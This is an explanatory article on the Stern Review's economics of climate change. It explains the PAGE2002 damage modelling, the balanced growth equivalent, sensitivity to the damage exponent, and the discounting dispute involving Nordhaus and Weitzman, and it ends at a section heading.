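# The Stern Review's case for early climate action: catastrophe risk, discounting, influence on policy, and lessons for AI risk

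## What the Stern Review was and the economics it used

The British Treasury published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* on 30 October 2006. Nicholas Stern, then head of the Government Economic Service, and his team concluded that strong early cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions would cost the world far less than the damage from unchecked warming. They based that conclusion on the prospect of very large losses and on a decision to count the welfare of people born centuries from now almost as heavily as that of people alive today. Economists have disputed ever since which of the two contributed more to the result. Anyone who weighs the cost of precautions against a possible catastrophe, including one from advanced artificial intelligence, has to settle similar questions about probability, time and cost.

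Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, announced the Review in July 2005 and wanted it to report to him and the prime minister, Tony Blair, by autumn 2006. According to the London School of Economics, where Stern is now a professor, the brief covered the economics of moving to a low-carbon economy worldwide, ways of adapting to a changed climate, and lessons for Britain's existing climate goals. Stern's team took outside submissions from October 2005 to January 2006 and visited several countries. Cambridge University Press published the report as a book in January 2007.

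Before leading the review, Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank, second permanent secretary at the Treasury, and director of policy and research for the prime minister's Commission for Africa, according to the biographical note in the book edition, *The Economics of Climate Change*. He also had a long academic career, working on taxation and economic development at British universities until 1993. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, saw the outlook of a public-finance economist in every chapter of the review.

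That outlook starts from the externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A driver pays for petrol but not for the harm her exhaust does to strangers, so she burns more than she would if she had to pay for both. The standard remedy is to put a price on the harm, and Stern's team called for a carbon price, along with support for low-carbon technology and the removal of barriers to saving energy. In slides titled *The Economics of Climate Change*, nine days after the Review was published, Stern (2006) called the problem "an externality with a difference" because it is global, long-term, uncertain, and potentially large and irreversible.

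Coverage of the Stern Review focused mainly on three figures, which Maryann Bird reported in *A Stern warning on global warming*. Stern's team estimated that without action, the costs and risks of climate change would equal a loss of at least 5 percent of world GDP each year, "now and forever". Including a wider range of risks and impacts could raise the loss to 20 percent or more. Avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent of GDP a year. The team also warned that climate change could disrupt economies and societies on a scale comparable to "the great wars and the economic depression" of the early twentieth century. But Stern called the report "essentially optimistic" because he thought there was still time to act.

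The Stern Review's 5 percent loss "now and forever" represents damage that starts small and grows over two centuries and beyond. The Review added up this damage and calculated what constant percentage cut in consumption, starting at once and never ending, would reduce welfare by the same amount. It did not predict that the world would be 5 percent poorer in 2007. This measure is called the balanced growth equivalent, and it explains why the summary gives a share of GDP while the fuller analysis gives a share of consumption per person.

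### The basic concepts

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they trap heat, so scientists convert them all into the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would have the same warming effect. In 2006 the concentration was roughly 430 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 equivalent, meaning that the gases together warmed the Earth as much as 430 molecules of CO2 in every million molecules of air would. According to the first chapter of the *Stern Review*, CO2 alone had risen from 280 ppm around 1750 to 380 ppm. Methane, nitrous oxide and the other gases that the Kyoto Protocol covers made up the rest, and the total was rising by about 2.3 ppm a year.

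Stern's team wanted to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations between 450 and 550 ppm, and they judged the lower figure already very difficult and costly to reach. The upper limit is close to double the pre-industrial level. At 2.3 ppm a year, concentrations would take about fifty years to rise the remaining 120 ppm, but emissions were growing, and the team thought a doubling could come as early as 2035 under business as usual, meaning no new policy to limit emissions. Most climate models linked a doubling to eventual warming of 2 to 5°C. To stay below the upper limit, the world would have to cut yearly emissions at least 25 percent below their 2006 level by 2050, and eventually by more than 80 percent.

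Cost-benefit analysis compares the gains and losses from a decision by putting them into one unit, usually money. If a town can build a flood wall for £10 million that will prevent £14 million of damage, the wall is worth building. If another half metre of height would cost £4 million and prevent only £3 million of further damage, the town should build the lower wall. The method can therefore show how much to do as well as whether to act. Climate economists call a path of emission cuts "optimal" when the last ton cut in each year costs as much as the harm it prevents.

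Nobody knows how much damage warming will do, and economists usually handle such uncertainty by calculating expected utility. They list the possible outcomes, give each a value in welfare ("utility") and take the average, weighted by probability. Averaging welfare gives a different answer from averaging money, because an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose a person with £40,000 a year faces a one-in-ten chance of falling to £4,000. Her average loss is £3,600. With a logarithmic utility function, in which every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, she would give up about £8,200 to eliminate the risk, more than twice the average loss. The Stern Review used the logarithmic function, so a small chance of ruin can account for a large part of the total expected loss of welfare.

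Discounting means giving future gains and losses less weight than present ones. Economists offer two reasons for it. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will benefit them less. People may also care less about welfare that comes later, which is called pure time preference. A formula called the Ramsey rule combines the two into the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future consumption loses value.

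Small differences in the discount rate have very large effects over centuries. In *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*, William Cline showed that at a rate of 1.5 percent, a dollar today is worth as much as $20 in 200 years. He also showed that if pure time preference alone is 3 percent, we may ask people 200 years from now to give up $370 so that we can enjoy one extra dollar, even if they are no richer than we are. Stern's team set pure time preference at 0.1 percent, which reduces the $370 to about $1.22. Climate policy is unusually sensitive to this choice because the costs come first and most of the benefits go to other people. The team estimated that emission cuts could do little to the climate of the next 40 or 50 years, but that cuts made in the next 10 or 20 years could profoundly change the climate in the second half of the century.

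### Climate economics before 2006

Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, in *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, call Nordhaus's 1991 article "To slow or not to slow" the first economic appraisal of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. Nordhaus went on to build DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model. DICE is an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links economic growth, emissions, warming and economic damage. In DICE, output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later output. The model then searches for the split of each year's income between consumption, investment and emission cuts that maximizes total discounted welfare.

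Early economic studies favored modest emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's 1992 results, the best policy cut emissions to 10 percent below business as usual, rising to 15 percent below in the following century, even though business-as-usual emissions more than tripled by 2100. Even holding emissions at their then-current level did net harm equal to 0.7 percent of discounted future consumption.

Nordhaus later called this pattern of modest cuts now and much deeper cuts later the climate-policy ramp. He argued that while capital is productive, the investments with the highest returns are mostly in machines, skills and research, including research into low-carbon energy. At a return of 5 percent a year, $100 invested today becomes about $1,150 in fifty years, and a richer society can then pay for deep cuts more easily. How steep the ramp should be depends on costs, damage, and how irreversible the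 damage is.

David Kelly and Charles Kolstad reviewed the models in 1999 and found a consensus among modellers that "modest controls are generally optimal", provided that interest rates were calibrated to the market and future economic growth was low. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described this advice as slowing climate change this century without trying to stop it.

Cline, of the Institute for International Economics in Washington, had disagreed from early on. In 1992 he published *The Economics of Global Warming*, which Nordhaus describes as the early precursor of Stern's report. Most economists of the time studied the damage from a doubling of CO2. Cline thought this was too short a view, because coal was abundant and the concentration would go on rising for centuries. He looked about 300 years ahead, and his central estimate was 10°C of warming by 2300. He estimated that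 a doubling would cost the United States 1 or 2 percent of GDP, and that the very long-run warming would cost 6 to 12 percent in the central cases and about 20 percent in the worse ones. In May 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Says Global Warming Will Hinder US Economy* described such projections as far higher than earlier ones.

Cline weighed this damage against the cost of an aggressive programme to cut world carbon emissions by a third, to 4 billion tons a year, and hold them there. The yearly cost peaked at about 3.5 percent of world output and then settled near 2.5 percent, well above the 1 percent that the Stern Review later estimated for its own programme. He set pure time preference at zero because he saw no reason for society to value a future person's dollar less when that person is no richer. With growth of 1 percent a year and an allowance for the investment that the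 programme would displace, his discount rate came to about 2 percent.

Cline's case for the programme depended on his treatment of risk as well as on the low discount rate. To reflect aversion to risk, he gave the high-damage scenario three times the weight of the low-damage one. With that weighting, each dollar spent on the programme brought benefits worth $1.30. Without it, at the same low discount rate, the benefits fell to 70 cents, less than the programme cost. The first detailed economic case for aggressive action therefore already left open whether discounting or risk mattered more to the result.

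Cline then ran Nordhaus's model, DICE, with different values of pure time preference. At Nordhaus's 3 percent, it reproduced the mild cuts of 10 to 15 percent over the first hundred years. At 0.5 percent, the best cut reached about 50 percent by 2100. At zero, the best path came close to Cline's own programme. He concluded that the discount rate was the main source of the gap between the two economists. They differed much less over the near term, because Cline recommended a gentler first decade while the science became more certain. His cuts of 10 to 15 percent from business as usual in that decade were not far from the model's results for the same years.

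Neither man's calculation included a catastrophe. Climate scientists at Princeton had just simulated a quadrupling of CO2 and found that the Atlantic circulation, which keeps northern Europe warm, shut down. Cline reported the finding, acknowledged that such scenarios were "simply absent" from the calculations, and asked readers to bear them in mind as a possible reason to do more. Cline (2004) returned to the problem in *Climate Change Assessment*, written for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which a panel of experts compared responses to global problems. He examined a "value-at-risk" strategy, which sets carbon taxes high enough to limit exposure to high damage, alongside an optimal carbon tax and the Kyoto Protocol.

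### Two arguments in one report

Stern's team built on both Cline's calculation and his separate concern about what it left out.

The first is a formal model. The Review ran an integrated assessment model called PAGE2002 many times with randomly drawn inputs, converted the simulated damage into welfare, discounted it at a near-zero rate of pure time preference, and expressed the result as the loss of 5 to 20 percent. Comparing that loss with a cost of 1 percent is an ordinary cost-benefit argument. Some of the runs allowed for catastrophic damage, so the risk of disaster is one part of this calculation too.

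The second argument is informal and does not depend on adding up the damages. The *Stern Review* warns that 5°C of warming would be far outside the experience of human civilisation and as large as the temperature difference between the last ice age and today. Several studies had put the chance of passing 5°C, once greenhouse gases doubled, as high as 20 percent. Thawing permafrost might release methane and add to the warming. If the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheets began to melt irreversibly, the sea would eventually rise by 5 to 12 metres. The comparison with the world wars and the Depression is part of this argument, which resembles the case for fire insurance. A householder pays a modest premium to avoid ruin, without first calculating the present value of the loss. In a twentieth-anniversary article in Prospect, also titled *The Stern Review*, members of the team go further and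 write that a percentage loss of GDP "seems spurious" for the events now being considered.

An economist can accept one argument and reject the other. A higher discount rate shrinks the damage estimate of 5 to 20 percent, because most of the modelled damage is far in the future, but it doesn't change the odds of 5°C of warming. Evidence that extreme warming is much less likely than the studies suggested would weaken the insurance argument, even for an economist who gives future generations full weight.

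## How the Review arrived at a loss of 5 to 20 percent

Stern's team presented the modelled loss in chapter 6 of the Review. Chris Hope, of Cambridge University's business school, had designed the model they used, PAGE2002, so that its results would reflect disagreement among scientists and economists. He gave 31 of the model's inputs a range of possible values, mostly taken from published studies, and a probability for the values within each range. Each run of the model draws a random value for each of these inputs, then calculates greenhouse-gas concentrations, warming and damage up to 2200. The team ran the model 1,000 times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce 1,000 possible futures, each with a different loss.

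Every run assumes the same economic growth before climate damage. Consumption per person rises by an average of 1.3 percent a year, from about $6,000 in 2001 to $79,000 in 2200, while population grows to 21.5 billion and emissions follow business as usual. Climate damage reduces each year's consumption but does not slow the underlying growth, so even a loss of a third would leave people in 2200 several times richer than people in 2001.

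The team modelled this economy under two climate scenarios. The baseline-climate scenario reproduces the range of warming published in 2001 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Average warming above the pre-industrial level is 3.9°C in 2100 and 7.4°C in 2200. The high-climate scenario adds feedbacks that researchers had only recently begun to quantify. Plants and soils absorb less carbon as they warm, and thawing permafrost and wetlands release more methane. These feedbacks raise the average to 4.3°C in 2100 and 8.6°C in 2200. The team did not say which scenario was more likely, or by how much, because nobody had an estimate.

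### From warming to damage

PAGE2002 calculates the damage from gradual warming with a short formula. Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change*, write it in simplified form as

d = β × (T / 2.5)^γ

where T is warming in degrees, d is the share of consumption lost, and β is the share lost at 2.5°C. The damage exponent, γ, sets how fast losses grow after that. Economists broadly agreed that β was small. The IPCC had summarised the literature as a loss of roughly 0 to 2 percent of world output at 2.5 to 3°C. They agreed much less about γ. The table below shows how much depends on it, using a β of 2 percent for illustration.

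| Warming | Loss if γ = 1 | Loss if γ = 1.3 | Loss if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| 7.4°C | 6% | 8% | 52% |

Hope drew the damage exponent γ from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a peak at 1.3 and a maximum of 3, which gives an average of about 1.8. Most runs therefore have a gently rising damage curve, and a few have a very steep one. Dietz, Hope and Patmore concede that γ is "essentially assumed", because studies of impacts become very sparse at warming of 4 or 5°C and above. Physics and biology give reasons to expect damage to rise faster than temperature, but they do not determine the exponent for the whole economy.

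The model applies this formula region by region to two kinds of harm. Market effects are losses in sectors such as farming and energy. Non-market effects are harm to human health and ecosystems, which economists have to convert into money before adding it to the market losses. Adaptation then removes 90 percent of the market effects in rich regions and half in Africa, Latin America, India and Southeast Asia. It removes a quarter of the non-market effects everywhere.

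Hope added a separate term for abrupt events, such as a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation or rapid melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. This term is zero until warming crosses a threshold, most likely at 5°C, although the draw can fall anywhere between 2 and 8°C. Beyond the threshold, the chance of a catastrophe rises by about 10 percentage points for each further degree. A catastrophe costs a region between 5 and 20 percent of its GDP, most likely 10 percent. (The match with the Review's headline range is a coincidence.)

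With the most likely values, 7.4°C of warming is 2.4 degrees past the threshold, so the chance of a catastrophe is 24 percent and the expected loss is 2.4 percent of GDP. As Dietz, Hope and Patmore write the equation, the model subtracts the expected loss in each run, rather than the full loss in some runs and nothing in others. This averages away part of the risk. They call the equation "a genuine guesstimate". The IPCC's 2001 report offered some evidence on the threshold, but almost none on the probability or the size of the loss.

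The damage is modest for most of this century. With market effects, non-market effects and catastrophe included, the average loss in 2100 is 2.6 percent of world output in the baseline scenario and 2.9 percent in the high-climate scenario. By 2200 the averages are 11.3 and 13.8 percent. The range of results also widens, and 90 percent of the high-climate runs have a loss between 2.9 and 35.2 percent in 2200. The average loss depends more on which effects are counted than on which climate scenario is used. With market effects alone, the average baseline loss in 2200 is 2.2 percent, and adding catastrophe raises it to 5.3 percent.

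### Turning 1,000 futures into one percentage

The team then had to reduce 1,000 versions of two centuries of rising losses to one number. They used the balanced growth equivalent, which expresses the losses as the constant percentage cut in consumption that would lower welfare by the same amount. For example, in a family of three generations whose welfare counts equally, climate change might cost the grandparents nothing, the parents 3 percent of their consumption and the children 12 percent.

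The Review used a logarithmic utility function, in which the welfare a person loses depends only on the percentage of consumption lost, not on how rich the person is. The grandparents keep 100 percent of their consumption, the parents 97 percent and the children 88 percent. Multiplying these shares and taking the cube root gives 94.9 percent, so a 5.1 percent cut for all three generations would reduce their total welfare by the same amount. An economist could report that climate change costs this family 5.1 percent "now and forever", even though the grandparents lose nothing.

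The general formula, for the logarithmic case, is

ln(1 − x) = Σ w ln(1 − d) ÷ Σ w

where d is the share of consumption lost in a given year, w is the weight of that year and x is the balanced growth equivalent loss. The weight is the size of the population, marked down by pure time preference. With many runs, the right-hand side is an average over all of them. The logarithm lets the worst runs pull the result up by more than their share of the average damage.

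The model stops in 2200, but the formula includes welfare in all later years, so the team assumed that the percentage lost in 2200 continues forever. In effect, this means that emissions fall immediately after 2200 to the amount that the Earth can absorb.

This assumption has a large effect on the result because, at a pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year, about 82 percent of the weight falls after 2200, even if population stays constant. The balanced growth equivalent is therefore close to the average loss in 2200, as the Review's figures show.

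| What the team counted | Average loss in 2200 | Balanced growth equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline climate, market effects | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, with catastrophe | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| The same, with non-market effects | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| High climate, all effects | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The headline figure is thus very nearly an estimate of the damage the world will suffer in 2200, after 7 or 8°C of warming. Impact studies provide very little evidence about damage at such temperatures. The total would be much lower if people after 2200 found a way to reverse the damage, and higher, as the team pointed out, if emissions kept growing after 2200.

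### The steps from 5 to 20 percent

The 5 percent figure covers market effects and the risk of catastrophe under the baseline climate scenario. It is an average across model runs, 90 percent of which lie between 0.6 and 12.3 percent. Adding harm to health and ecosystems raises the average to about 11 percent, with a range of 2.2 to 27.4 percent. This increase is one of the two largest in the sequence, and it depends on the prices economists put on illness, early death and lost species. The underlying estimates of non-market harm ran from nothing to 1.5 percent of GDP at 2.5°C of warming, and the model extrapolated them to much higher temperatures. Switching to the high-climate scenario brings the loss to about 14 percent.

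Stern's team computed those three figures, but the last step, to 20 percent, was a judgment. Poor regions will suffer more than their share of the damage, and since money matters more to the poor, a consistent calculation would give their losses extra weight. The team did not have time to do this with the model, so they estimated roughly what it would add. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) later replied to critics in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, where they list the adjustment, about 6 percentage points, among their "back-of-the-envelope" calculations.

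The computed figures are not well founded. The 5 percent figure depends on Hope's guesses about catastrophe, and the 14 percent figure depends on a scenario with no stated probability. The 20 percent upper figure is the least secure because it adds a rough adjustment to a scenario of unknown likelihood.

The catastrophe term accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the loss, which is more than half of the 5 percent estimate but only about a quarter of the 11 percent estimate. Most of the modelled loss in the 11 percent estimate comes from gradual warming, whose damage rises steadily until 2200. This gradual damage can also become disastrous in runs that combine a high damage exponent with strong warming, so the catastrophe term understates how much of the total loss comes from extreme outcomes.

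### What moves the result

Dietz, Hope and Patmore wrote their paper to show that the treatment of risk contributed as much to the Review's high figures as the low discount rate did. They calculated the baseline loss in four ways. When they set every uncertain input to its most likely value, as a modeller with a single best guess would, the loss was 3.5 percent. Setting every input to its average raised it to 8 percent. When they let the inputs vary at random and averaged consumption across the runs, the loss was 10.4 percent. The full calculation, which averages welfare instead of consumption, gave 11.1 percent. Their total for the high-climate scenario was 14.7 percent. Both totals differ slightly from the Review's.

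The single best guess and the full calculation differ by 7.6 points, and more than half of that comes from replacing most likely values with averages. Several inputs have a long tail of bad values, which a best guess leaves out. The exponent, for example, is most likely to be 1.3 but averages 1.8. Risk aversion in the strict sense, the extra weight that the utility function gives to poor futures, adds only 0.7 points in the baseline scenario and 2 points in the high-climate scenario.

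So the treatment of risk, as Dietz, Hope and Patmore call it, mainly means including unlikely but costly values of the inputs. A risk-neutral economist who accepts Hope's ranges would still have to accept most of the increase, though she could object to the discount rate. Raising pure time preference to 1.5 percent cuts the baseline loss by 7.8 points, almost exactly as much as using the best guess does, and also shrinks the contribution of risk. Dietz, Hope and Patmore acknowledge that distant dangers almost always matter only if the discount rate is low.

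In their reply to critics, Dietz and colleagues compared other assumptions with the central case, which has a baseline loss of about 11 percent. The last two rows are their rough estimates, and the effects cannot simply be added together.

| Change to the central case | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Use the most likely value of every input | −7.6 points |
| Leave out catastrophe | −2.9 points |
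| Make poor regions as resilient as the EU in 2100 | −1.5 points |
| Use the high-climate scenario | +3.6 points |
| Fix the damage exponent at 3 | +23.3 points |
| Cut population growth by 40 percent, with the same emissions | −4 points |
| Give extra weight to losses in poor regions | +6 points |

The estimated loss is especially sensitive to the damage exponent. Stern's team had already drawn attention to this in a postscript to the Review that tested different exponents. In the runs by Dietz, Hope and Patmore, the loss is 5.4 percent with an exponent of 1, 10.4 percent with an exponent of 2, and 33.3 percent with an exponent of 3. (The reply's figure implies a loss about one percentage point higher.) With much stronger aversion to risk, the loss at an exponent of 3 reaches 51.9 percent, and fewer than one in twenty runs account for most of it.

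The size of a catastrophe matters much less at the Review's own settings. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent of GDP increases the total loss from 7.9 to 12.9 percent. The result is therefore most sensitive to the shape of the damage curve at temperatures where there is the least evidence. Dietz, Hope and Patmore conclude from this that such models can give an order of magnitude, but not a precise estimate of damage or a precise best path for emissions.

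The team took their emissions from an IPCC scenario called A2, which also has a very large future population. The formula weights each year by the number of people alive, so a population of 21.5 billion in 2200 makes the heavy losses late in the period count for more. The team thought the scenario's emissions were plausible but acknowledged that its population was very high.

### Double counting and fixed vulnerability

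Dietz and colleagues compared Hope's model, PAGE2002, with models by Nordhaus, the economist Richard Tol and Robert Mendelsohn of Yale. The models' damage estimates differed partly because Mendelsohn left out health and ecosystems and Tol left out abrupt changes in the climate. Before any discounting, PAGE2002's average damage at each temperature was near the middle of the group. Critics therefore looked for the source of the Review's high total in the steps that came after the damage estimates.

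Tol and Gary Yohe, an economist at Wesleyan University, agreed that there was an economic case for climate policy. But they argued that the Review had counted risk twice and had assumed people's vulnerability to climate change would stay constant for centuries.

The double-counting charge makes most sense for catastrophe. Nordhaus and his co-author Joseph Boyer had earlier estimated how much people would pay to avoid the risk of catastrophe, assuming much stronger risk aversion than the logarithmic function implies. Such an estimate already includes a premium for risk, so a modeller who enters it as ordinary damage and then calculates expected utility counts risk aversion twice.

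Dietz and colleagues answered that the Review had, if anything, understated the risk. Hope often built his ranges from the best guesses of different studies. Five studies might each give a best guess of about 2 percent and a range that extends to 6 percent, but a range built only from the best guesses would leave out the 6. The model also omits conflict, mass migration and any dangers not yet discovered.

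This is a good reason to think the ranges are too narrow, but it does not rebut the more specific criticism that some inputs already included a risk premium. Both could be true. Even so, double counting cannot explain why the Review's total was several times higher than earlier ones. If the team had averaged consumption instead of welfare, which would have removed risk aversion from the final step, the baseline loss would have fallen only from 11.1 to 10.4 percent. Removing the catastrophe term would have left a loss of about 8 percent.

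Fixed vulnerability is a more serious problem, because most of the estimated loss occurs in the distant future. In the model, average income in 2200 is about thirteen times its 2001 level, yet adaptation prevents the same proportion of the damage as it does today. Richer societies usually have better hospitals, sturdier houses and fewer people who live off the land.

In response, Dietz and colleagues ran the model with vulnerability in Africa, Latin America, India and Southeast Asia dropping to the European Union's level in 2100. The loss fell by only 1.5 percentage points. They also argued that the model's assumptions about adaptation were already optimistic. It assumes that rich regions avoid 90 percent of market damage at any temperature, and that the cost of adapting rises less than in proportion to warming. They thought that at 5°C people would have to evacuate coasts and abandon farms,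 which costs far more per degree than new crops or higher sea walls.

*The Stern Review: A deconstruction* uses a simple model, fitted to reproduce the Review's damage estimates, and finds "enormous sensitivity" to the assumption that regional vulnerability stays constant. Changing one assumption at a time within reasonable limits could cut the estimated damage by as much as 84 percent, but that figure covers assumptions about pure time preference and aversion to risk and inequality as well as vulnerability.

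Stern's team ran a narrow test. It brought poor regions up to Europe's level but did not let Europe, or the world as a whole, become less vulnerable as incomes rose. A small effect from the first change does not show that the second would also have a small effect. But adaptation to 7°C of warming has no precedent, so there is little basis for assuming that wealth would protect people from most of the harm. Assuming that vulnerability does not fall as incomes rise makes the estimate more uncertain than the team's 1.5 points suggest, and probably too high if warming stays near the lower end of the range.

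Other economists thought the Review's figures were too low. *Did the Stern Review Underestimate US and Global Climate Change?* re-examines PAGE2002's surprisingly small estimates for the United States and concludes that the Review may well have understated damage there and worldwide. A separate estimate, covering only hurricanes, property lost to rising seas, energy costs and water supply, had put American losses at 1.8 percent of GDP a year by 2100.

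### Damage estimates since the Review

Since 2006, economists have increasingly estimated climate damage from historical records of temperature and output, and their results now vary more than those of the models in Stern's time. In the version of DICE that Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, 3°C of warming reduces world output by 3.1 percent and 4.5°C reduces it by 7 percent. At 3.9°C, the Review's baseline warming for 2100, the loss would be about 5 percent, roughly twice the Review's average loss for that year.

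Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached a much higher figure in a working paper of the same year, estimating that one extra degree of global warming lowers world GDP by 12 percent. Earlier statistical studies had mostly compared each country's output with its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig looked instead at changes in global temperature, which are more closely tied to extreme weather.

In December 2025, the journal *Nature* retracted a paper containing another prominent estimate of climate damage. In the paper, published in April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19 percent by mid-century, compared with a world without further climate change. Other researchers then found that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results.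 Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent.

The retraction removed one of the highest estimates, but the remaining ones are still higher than those of 2006. The Review's estimate of yearly losses in 2100, between 2 and 3 percent, now looks low even compared with Nordhaus's figures. Its total is harder to check against the new work because most of it comes from losses after 2200, at temperatures for which there is no historical record of economic damage.

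## The dispute over discounting the future

Most of the Review's modelled loss falls after 2200, so its size depends on how much a loss that far away counts today. Stern's team used the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. A person whose consumption rises by 1 percent gets about 1 percent less welfare from her next dollar if η is 1, and about 2 percent less if η is 2.

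The Stern Review set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, and consumption in its model grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year. Its discount rate was therefore 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent. At that rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $250 today.

Only δ is close to zero in this calculation. The economist Quiggin (2006) complained in *reviewing the stern review again* that several commentators, including the economist Hal Varian, had written as if a near-zero δ meant a near-zero discount rate on money. The terminology was also confusing, because Nordhaus's 2006 paper calls δ the "social discount rate", a name many economists give to r. Nearly all of Stern's 1.4 percent comes from growth. His team gave less weight to a dollar in 2100 than to a dollar in 2006, mainly because they expected people in 2100 to be richer.

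### The case for a δ of 0.1 percent

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value a pleasure less because it comes later, and Stern's team agreed. In their view, a person's date of birth gives a government no reason to care less about her. They allowed one exception, because future people may never exist. If an asteroid or a war wipes out humanity, no one will be left to benefit from today's emission cuts. The team therefore treated the pure time discount rate, δ, as the yearly chance of extinction.

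A 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year gives humanity about a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that mostly sides with Stern, calls the 0.1 percent figure arbitrary, and Nordhaus found it only vaguely justified. It is a rather gloomy guess, and a more hopeful one would lower δ and make the estimated loss larger still. But extinction is only one way emission cuts could turn out to be useless. If later generations find a cheap way to take carbon out of the air, some of today's effort will have been unnecessary. An economist who discounts for the chance of extinction should probably discount for that chance too.

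Stern answered his critics by explaining what a higher δ would mean. At 1.5 percent, he said, your grandchildren's lives count half as much as yours because they live fifty years later. If 1.5 percent were the annual chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 22 percent chance of surviving a century. Anyone who prefers that rate therefore needs a justification other than extinction risk for most of it.

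Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that the Review ignores agent-relative ethics, the view that a person may owe more to those close to her than to strangers. A mother who saves for her own children before other people's does nothing wrong, and the same partiality could extend to her own generation. Beckerman and Hepburn trace the idea to David Hume and think it matches how most people around the world feel about later generations. But it works better as a description of how families behave than as a guide for government policy. Governments routinely restrain partiality, for instance by forbidding officials to favour their relatives.

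Nordhaus listed other principles that a reasonable person might hold. Each generation could leave its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as well as machines. Or society could maximise the well-being of the poorest generation, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. Since that generation is probably the present one, people today would consume more. A third principle would protect people against the worst possible path, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines and grain. Nordhaus did not choose among these principles, but wanted to show that treating generations equally doesn't lead to a single formula. He also repeated the economist Tjalling Koopmans's warning against fixing δ before seeing what it implies.

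### Weitzman's example with two dates

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the dispute to a calculation that fits on one line. The world can give up 1 percent of GDP now to avoid losing 5 percent of GDP a century from now. The loss in dollars grows with the economy, at rate g, while discounting shrinks its present value at rate r. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

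B/C = 5 × e^(100(g − r))

With Stern's values, g − r is −0.1 percent and the ratio is 4.5, so the world should obviously pay. Weitzman then tried values he guessed most economists would accept, a "trio of twos" with δ and g at 2 percent and η at 2. The discount rate rises to 6 percent, g − r falls to −4 percent, and the ratio falls to about 0.1, so the same policy returns about ten cents for each dollar spent.

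Growth has almost no effect on the first result. From the Ramsey rule, the gap between r and g is

r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

When η is 1, the last term vanishes and the gap equals δ, however fast the economy grows. Because Stern's δ is close to zero, losing 1 percent of GDP in the distant future then counts nearly as much as losing 1 percent today. Weitzman called this "stacking the deck" in favour of giving up a share of income now to save a share later. He also pointed out that a discount rate of 6 percent can come from δ = 0 and η = 3. An economist can therefore agree with Stern that all generations count equally and still reject the policy.

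At 6 percent, a loss a century away has one hundredth of the present value that it has at 1.4 percent, so the choice of rate matters as much as a hundredfold disagreement about the damage. The example leaves out everything that happens after that date. This makes little difference at 6 percent, but at Stern's values it omits most of the loss. Weitzman also thought economists knew much less about the right rate than they admitted.

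### Nordhaus's three runs

Nordhaus tested the same suspicion with a full model, DICE. He updated it to 2005 data and calculated the carbon price at which the cost of cutting one more ton equals the damage it prevents. He ran the calculation three times, changing only the discounting.

| | δ | η | Price in 2005, per ton of carbon | Per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, standard DICE | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17.12 | $4.70 |
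| Run 2, Stern's discounting | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | $43 |
| Run 3, recalibrated | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | $5.30 |
| The Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

The first run produces the climate-policy ramp. The carbon price rises to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100, emission cuts grow from 6 percent in 2005 to 25 percent in 2100, and the world warms by about 1.8°C over the century. With Stern's discounting, the best policy cuts emissions by half as early as 2015.

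For the third run, Nordhaus kept δ near zero and asked which η would fit the economy he observed. Suppose capital earns 5 percent a year and consumption grows by 2 percent. The Ramsey rule then requires a δ of 3 percent if η is 1, or an η of 2.5 if δ is zero. Nordhaus considered Stern's values of δ and η inconsistent with this evidence because together they imply a return on capital far below what investors earn. In DICE, which also has growing population and changing growth rates, the η that fits a δ of 0.1 percent is 2.25. This combination reproduces the ramp almost exactly.

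Nordhaus wrote that the Review's results depend "decisively" on a near-zero δ. But his third run shows that a δ of 0.1 percent is compatible with a carbon price below $20 if η is high enough. The price depends on the overall discount rate r, to which both parameters contribute. Anyone defending Stern's policy therefore has to defend η = 1 as well as the equal treatment of generations.

The runs also show that discounting explains only part of the gap. Switching to Stern's parameters multiplies the price by about nine, to $159, but the Review's price is $311, about twice as high. Nordhaus said he could not identify the reasons for the remaining difference, since the two figures come from different models and results become extremely sensitive when δ is close to zero.

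### The wrinkle in the year 2200

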